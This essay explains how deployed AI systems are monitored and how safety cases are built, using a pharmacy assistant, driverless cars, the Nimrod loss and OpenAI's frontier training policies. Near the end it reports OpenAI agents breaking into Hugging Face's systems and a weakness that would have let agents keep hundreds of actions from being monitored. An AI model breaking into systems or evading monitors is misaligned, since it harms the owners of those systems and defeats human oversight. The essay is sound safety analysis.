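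Unfamiliar data isn't necessarily harmful. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that raised more alerts when a fake-speech detector received recordings from new sources, as intended. It also readily flagged recordings from the same collection as the training data. The pharmacy's drift detector would probably raise an alarm every winter as questions about flu replaced questions about hay fever, even if the assistant answered them all correctly.

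The opposite can happen too. If a manufacturer halves the recommended dose of a painkiller, customers may go on asking the same questions while the assistant's old answers become dangerous. A detector that looks only at questions will miss this. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore defines a harmful shift by its effect on performance. If *R*₀ is the expected loss under normal conditions, *R*ₜ the loss at time *t* and *ε* the tolerated increase, the monitor should raise an alarm when

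*R*ₜ > *R*₀ + *ε*.

This is much closer to what the pharmacy wants to know, but estimating *R*ₜ again requires some correct answers. The pharmacy also has to balance detecting increases quickly against raising false alarms, since a small increase in a few conversations may be chance.

### Near misses

Severe harm is often too rare to show a trend, but the events that lead up to it may be common enough to count. Suppose that one dangerous dose in 200 injures a child. If the assistant gives 40 such doses in one month and 80 in the next, the expected number of injuries rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Most likely nobody is hurt in either month, in which case the increase is visible only in the count of dangerous doses.

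For driverless cars, near misses include braking hard, passing very close to a pedestrian, and driving past a stopped school bus when no child is in the way. Koopman argues that an event that could have caused severe harm is a safety issue even when no harm results, because "Getting lucky doesn't scale." He wants companies to fix an edge case the first time it appears, before it becomes a news story.

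Limits enforced outside the model produce such records. Each time the payment service refuses to pay a stranger, it records a failure by the agent that cost the pharmacy nothing. If refusals rise from two a week to twenty, staff know that the agent has become worse or that someone is attacking it. The robot's braking controller gives a similar warning each time it takes over.

However, the link between near misses and harm can change. A patch might remove the many doses that are slightly too high and leave the few that are lethal. Near misses would then fall sharply while the danger to children stayed almost the same. The pharmacy should therefore record how much harm each near miss could have caused and, once it has enough data, check whether the ratio of near misses to actual injuries stays stable.

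### Incident databases

Public databases collect failures from many companies. Rao and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor and a tracker at MIT. These databases help developers find kinds of failure they hadn't considered, but are much less useful for estimating how often failures happen, because they seldom include the number of times people used the system.

The number of reports depends on several things at once:

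reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed and reported.

Suppose people use an assistant 100 million times in a year, it fails once in a million uses, and 10% of failures are reported to a database. The database receives 10 reports. The next year, use rises to 400 million, the failure rate halves, and the share of failures reported doubles to 20%, so the database receives 40 reports. Someone who looked only at the reports would think the assistant had become four times as dangerous, even though it failed half as often per use.

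The share of failures reported also varies between kinds of harm. Participants in NIST's workshops said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report their own failures. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine is likely to appear in a newspaper, while a slightly wrong dose given in a private conversation may never be reported. Harm spread thinly across thousands of people may not look like an incident to any one of them. Combining figures from different databases doesn't solve the problem, because each has its own criteria for what counts as an incident.

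### Legal duties in the European Union

Legal duties can make reporting less dependent on goodwill and publicity. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

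An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. Whether these duties would cover the pharmacy's assistant depends on how it is classified, for example as a medical device. Developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk already have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

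The deadlines start when the provider learns of an incident, so they would achieve little if the provider had no duty to look for problems. The Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose and the parent recognises the mistake, the provider has a near miss to investigate but doesn't have to report it as a serious incident.

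## Combining the evidence in a safety case

After an incident, someone has to decide whether the system may stay in use. Patches, tests, proofs and alarms each provide only part of the evidence for that decision. A safety case combines them in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

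### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system that is true or false. Evidence is an observation, such as a test log. An argument is the reason why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Claims, arguments and evidence form a tree, with one claim about the whole system at the top and evidence at the bottom.

Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

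*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) says every step of the argument should be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. "We have dealt with each hazard on our list, so the system is safe" is not deductive. It also needs the claim that the list is complete, and evidence for that claim. If the people writing the safety case can't supply both, they should mark the gap.

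A defeater is a doubt that, if correct, would invalidate the argument. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence may not support the claim, such as the tests having used an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a failure that the claim rules out.

### A safety case for a refund agent

Suppose the pharmacy has a customer-service agent that reads complaints about orders, can issue refunds, and handles 1,000 requests a day. The pharmacy wants to claim that version 7 of the agent is safe enough to use for the next three months, and has four kinds of evidence.

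| Claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay out more than £5,000 in a day | A machine-checked proof about the refund service, the ordinary code that sends the money | Another program can also send refunds |
| It decides fewer than 1 request in 1,000 wrongly | 3,000 past requests, chosen at random, with no wrong decisions | The staff who checked the decisions missed some errors |
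| Staff will notice a surge in wrong refunds and stop the agent within a day | A drill in which the monitor flagged 57 of 60 planted wrong refunds and staff stopped the agent in three hours | Fraudsters use a trick unlike the planted ones |
| Failures seen so far are now rare | A record of 40 failures, each with its patch and retests | Some patches work only for the original wording |

The proof covers everything the model could output, but it concerns only the total, not whether individual refunds are correct. The test bound, from the rule of three, covers correctness, but only for requests like those in the sample. The monitor matters when conditions change and the test bound no longer applies.

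The patch record is the weakest of the four. Evidence is useful only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the probability of the evidence *e* in the two cases:

[P(*e* | claim true) − P(*e* | claim false)] / [P(*e* | claim true) + P(*e* | claim false)].

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence and 0 for evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Suppose someone offers the patch record as evidence for the second claim, that the agent makes few errors overall. A pharmacy with a good agent might have a 90% chance of holding such a record, and one with a bad agent might have an 80% chance, because both pharmacies patch the failures they find. The measure is then 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06. An agent that errs once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and one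 that errs once in 500 has a 0.25% chance, so the measure for passing is 0.99. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough ratings such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers. The pharmacy can still use the patch record as a source of test cases and hints about hazards.

Even if all four claims are true, the agent may still be unsafe. Suppose a customer receives the wrong medicine. She writes that her tablets are a different colour from usual and asks for her money back. The agent refunds £8, as the refund policy requires, but nobody tells a pharmacist. The daily total is far below the limit, a checker would mark the decision as correct, the monitor flags nothing, and no earlier failure looked like this one.

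The missing claim is that the pharmacy has thought of every serious way in which the agent could do harm. None of its four kinds of evidence supports this. The pharmacy could find more hazards by asking pharmacists to look for them and by studying complaints and other companies' incidents, but this would not show that its list of hazards is complete.

### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the pharmacy adds two checks before each refund goes out, and each check misses 1% of wrong refunds. If the checks fail independently, 0.01 × 0.01 of wrong refunds, or 1 in 10,000, get past both checks.

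Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a forged courier's note that both accept. If *m* is the share of wrong refunds that each check misses and *b* is the share of those misses with a common cause, both checks miss

*bm* + ((1 − *b*)*m*)² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or about 1 in 900. That is nearly eleven times worse than under independence, and almost all of it comes from the first term. Adding a third check that accepts the same forged note would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000, so the pharmacy would do better to find the common cause and remove it.

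It can also measure how often the checks fail together. Of 10,000 wrong refunds planted as a test, about one should get past every check if the checks fail independently, and about eleven if a tenth of their misses share a cause. But this test covers only the kinds of wrong refund that somebody thought to plant.

Arguments can also share a cause of failure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp and lists the known defeaters. One is that two claims about what the AI cannot do rest on the same indirect evaluation method, so a flaw in that method would undermine both.

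Doubts about separate claims also add up. If the pharmacy is 95% confident in each of five claims and needs all five to be true, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%.

Layers are more convincing when they work in different ways. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain has two protection systems, one that runs on software and a simpler one built from hardware, and either can act alone. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the original plan required the software system to fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the assessors could make a stronger claim for the hardware. Regulators accepted that figure, and extensive testing later supported it. Bishop and colleagues think the regulators and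 assessors should also have put a number on how confident they were, which neither did.

### Edge cases that nobody has listed

Bloomfield and Rushby require anyone writing a safety case to search thoroughly for defeaters, and then either answer each one or consciously accept it as a "residual doubt". A case does not meet this standard if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed. Taken strictly, this would rule out almost any case for an open-ended language model, which will nearly always have edge cases that nobody has listed.

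The pharmacy can at least treat unlisted edge cases as a known uncertainty. It needs to estimate how often new ones will appear, limit the harm they can do and decide in advance how to respond.

The pharmacy can make the estimate from last month's records. If 6 failure modes appeared exactly once in 30,000 requests, and the pharmacy made no patches during the month, the Good-Turing estimate is one new mode per 5,000 requests, or about 6 next month. The pharmacy can include this prediction in the safety case. If 20 new modes appear instead, the pharmacy has a reason to suspend the agent and reopen the case.

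The daily limit caps the money that any unlisted failure can cost, but it doesn't help the customer with the wrong tablets. To reduce such harms, the pharmacy could let the agent handle only late, lost or damaged parcels and send every other request to a person. Some customers would still describe the wrong tablets as "damaged", so some of these requests would still reach the agent.

Authors are often tempted to claim too much about unknown events. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines an earlier cyberattack case, which includes the claim "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". The earlier case names a defeater against the evidence for this claim but doesn't explain whether its authors would answer it or accept the risk. A monitor's record of catching every attack so far can't support a claim about all novel attacks.

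### Revising the case after a patch

Suppose the agent refunds a parcel that has arrived safely, because the courier's page said "left with neighbour" and the agent took this to mean "lost". An engineer adds an instruction to the prompt, which creates version 8. The pharmacy then has to go through the case claim by claim:

- The proof about the daily limit still holds, because the refund service has not changed.
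- The test bound applied to version 7, so the pharmacy has to run the 3,000 requests again.
- The monitor's catch rate may have changed, because version 8 may make different kinds of mistake.
- The patch record gains a failure, a fix and a retest.

The pharmacy also has to check whether the failure belongs to a hazard already on its list. A refund for a parcel that arrived is an ordinary wrong decision, so the list doesn't need to change. The wrong tablets would have shown that the list was incomplete, and the pharmacy would then have needed to look for other medical problems hidden in complaints about orders.

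A patch can affect evidence in less obvious ways. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which is whatever decides if a test result is correct. If a developer checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of a system but the requirements have since changed, the check gives no information about how well the oracle works under the new requirements, and it may have no value as evidence. For example, if the pharmacy changes its refund policy, staff who were good at spotting errors under the old policy may miss errors under the new one.

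Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers in other industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of use. They criticise much of the work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for concentrating on the decision to release. In their comparison, an aircraft engine is safe because of many design decisions made during development, not because nothing went wrong in tests of the finished aircraft.

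### Safety cases for driverless cars

UL 4600, the autonomous-vehicle standard that calls for a safety case, is voluntary and dates from 2020. It gives the developer a long list of hazards and pitfalls to consider and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. It also calls for "safety performance indicators", measurements that show whether claims in the case still hold once the vehicle is in use. For the refund agent, one such indicator would be the monthly number of new failure modes.

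Companies have published the outlines of their safety cases but little of the evidence. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, released its *Safety Case Framework* in 2021. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, supported by claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo's staff described the company's approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023).

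An outsider can use such documents to criticise the structure of an argument, for example by pointing out a hazard it omits. Checking whether the evidence is good enough is much harder. Nobody could have learned from Waymo's published approach that a software release in August 2025 had changed how its cars treated stopped school buses. Outsiders can use the crash reports to check only the claims about crashes.

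### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote sketches and templates, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to safety cases in their safety policies.

OpenAI went further after July 2026, when its agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be difficult to make such cases as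 rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

OpenAI's guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI wants the safety case to be reviewed. A colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

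These are sensible rules, and the last one allows for a discovery to overturn a safety case. But as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, they cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls them a good list of aspirations but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular about relying on a list of the remaining risks, which raises the same problem of completeness that the pharmacy faces.

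OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November, and describes several layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". The shared-cause problem applies here too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A single cause could therefore have produced hundreds of misses, and a monitor's average miss rate would not have revealed this risk. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

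### What outsiders can check at OpenAI

OpenAI has published its guidelines and a general description of its safeguards, but it does not appear to have published a complete safety case. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
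| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to testing a safety case. Its team of six has four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

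Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and approves which models, documents and researchers Transluce can access. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. thezvi welcomes the assessments but agrees that they fall short of that promise, and adds that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

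Readers outside these organisations will be able to see what the assessors conclude and what the assessors were not allowed to examine, but they won't be able to check most of the evidence. Transluce also can't publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to notice less of the evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

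Her argument draws on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most probable cause was fuel reaching a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. Instead, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

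The Nimrod's 30 good years of use, with each known problem repaired, made people less willing to look for problems that had not yet caused an accident. A record of patches to an AI system could have the same effect.

One safeguard is to have independent people review the case. Britain's nuclear regulator expects a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software and the test programme. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do the job properly. Independent review achieves little if the reviewers lack the time, access or will to find fault.

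Haddon-Cave also proposed calling safety cases "risk cases", to focus attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases and rejected them. Feakins and colleagues think the deeper problem is "paper safety", in which people use a safety case merely to approve decisions that others have already made. Their proposed remedy is to base the case on risk management from the start.

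Bloomfield and Rushby would make the search for defeaters part of the case. They suggest that the people writing the case also write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. For the refund agent, someone would have to make the strongest argument they could that it will hurt a customer. That person would be more likely to think of the wrong tablets than a colleague who had to show that the agent is safe. OpenAI's dissents have a similar purpose, although colleagues of the training team write them.

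Authors can fake this search as well. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more rigorous than it is. A pharmacy could list fifty weak objections, answer them all and leave out the strong one. *Defeater Cards* asks authors to record how much damage each doubt could do and why they dismissed it, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. Reviewers can also look for signs that a doubt changed the argument. In the RobotCorp case, for example, the authors withdrew one step because they had no evidence for it.
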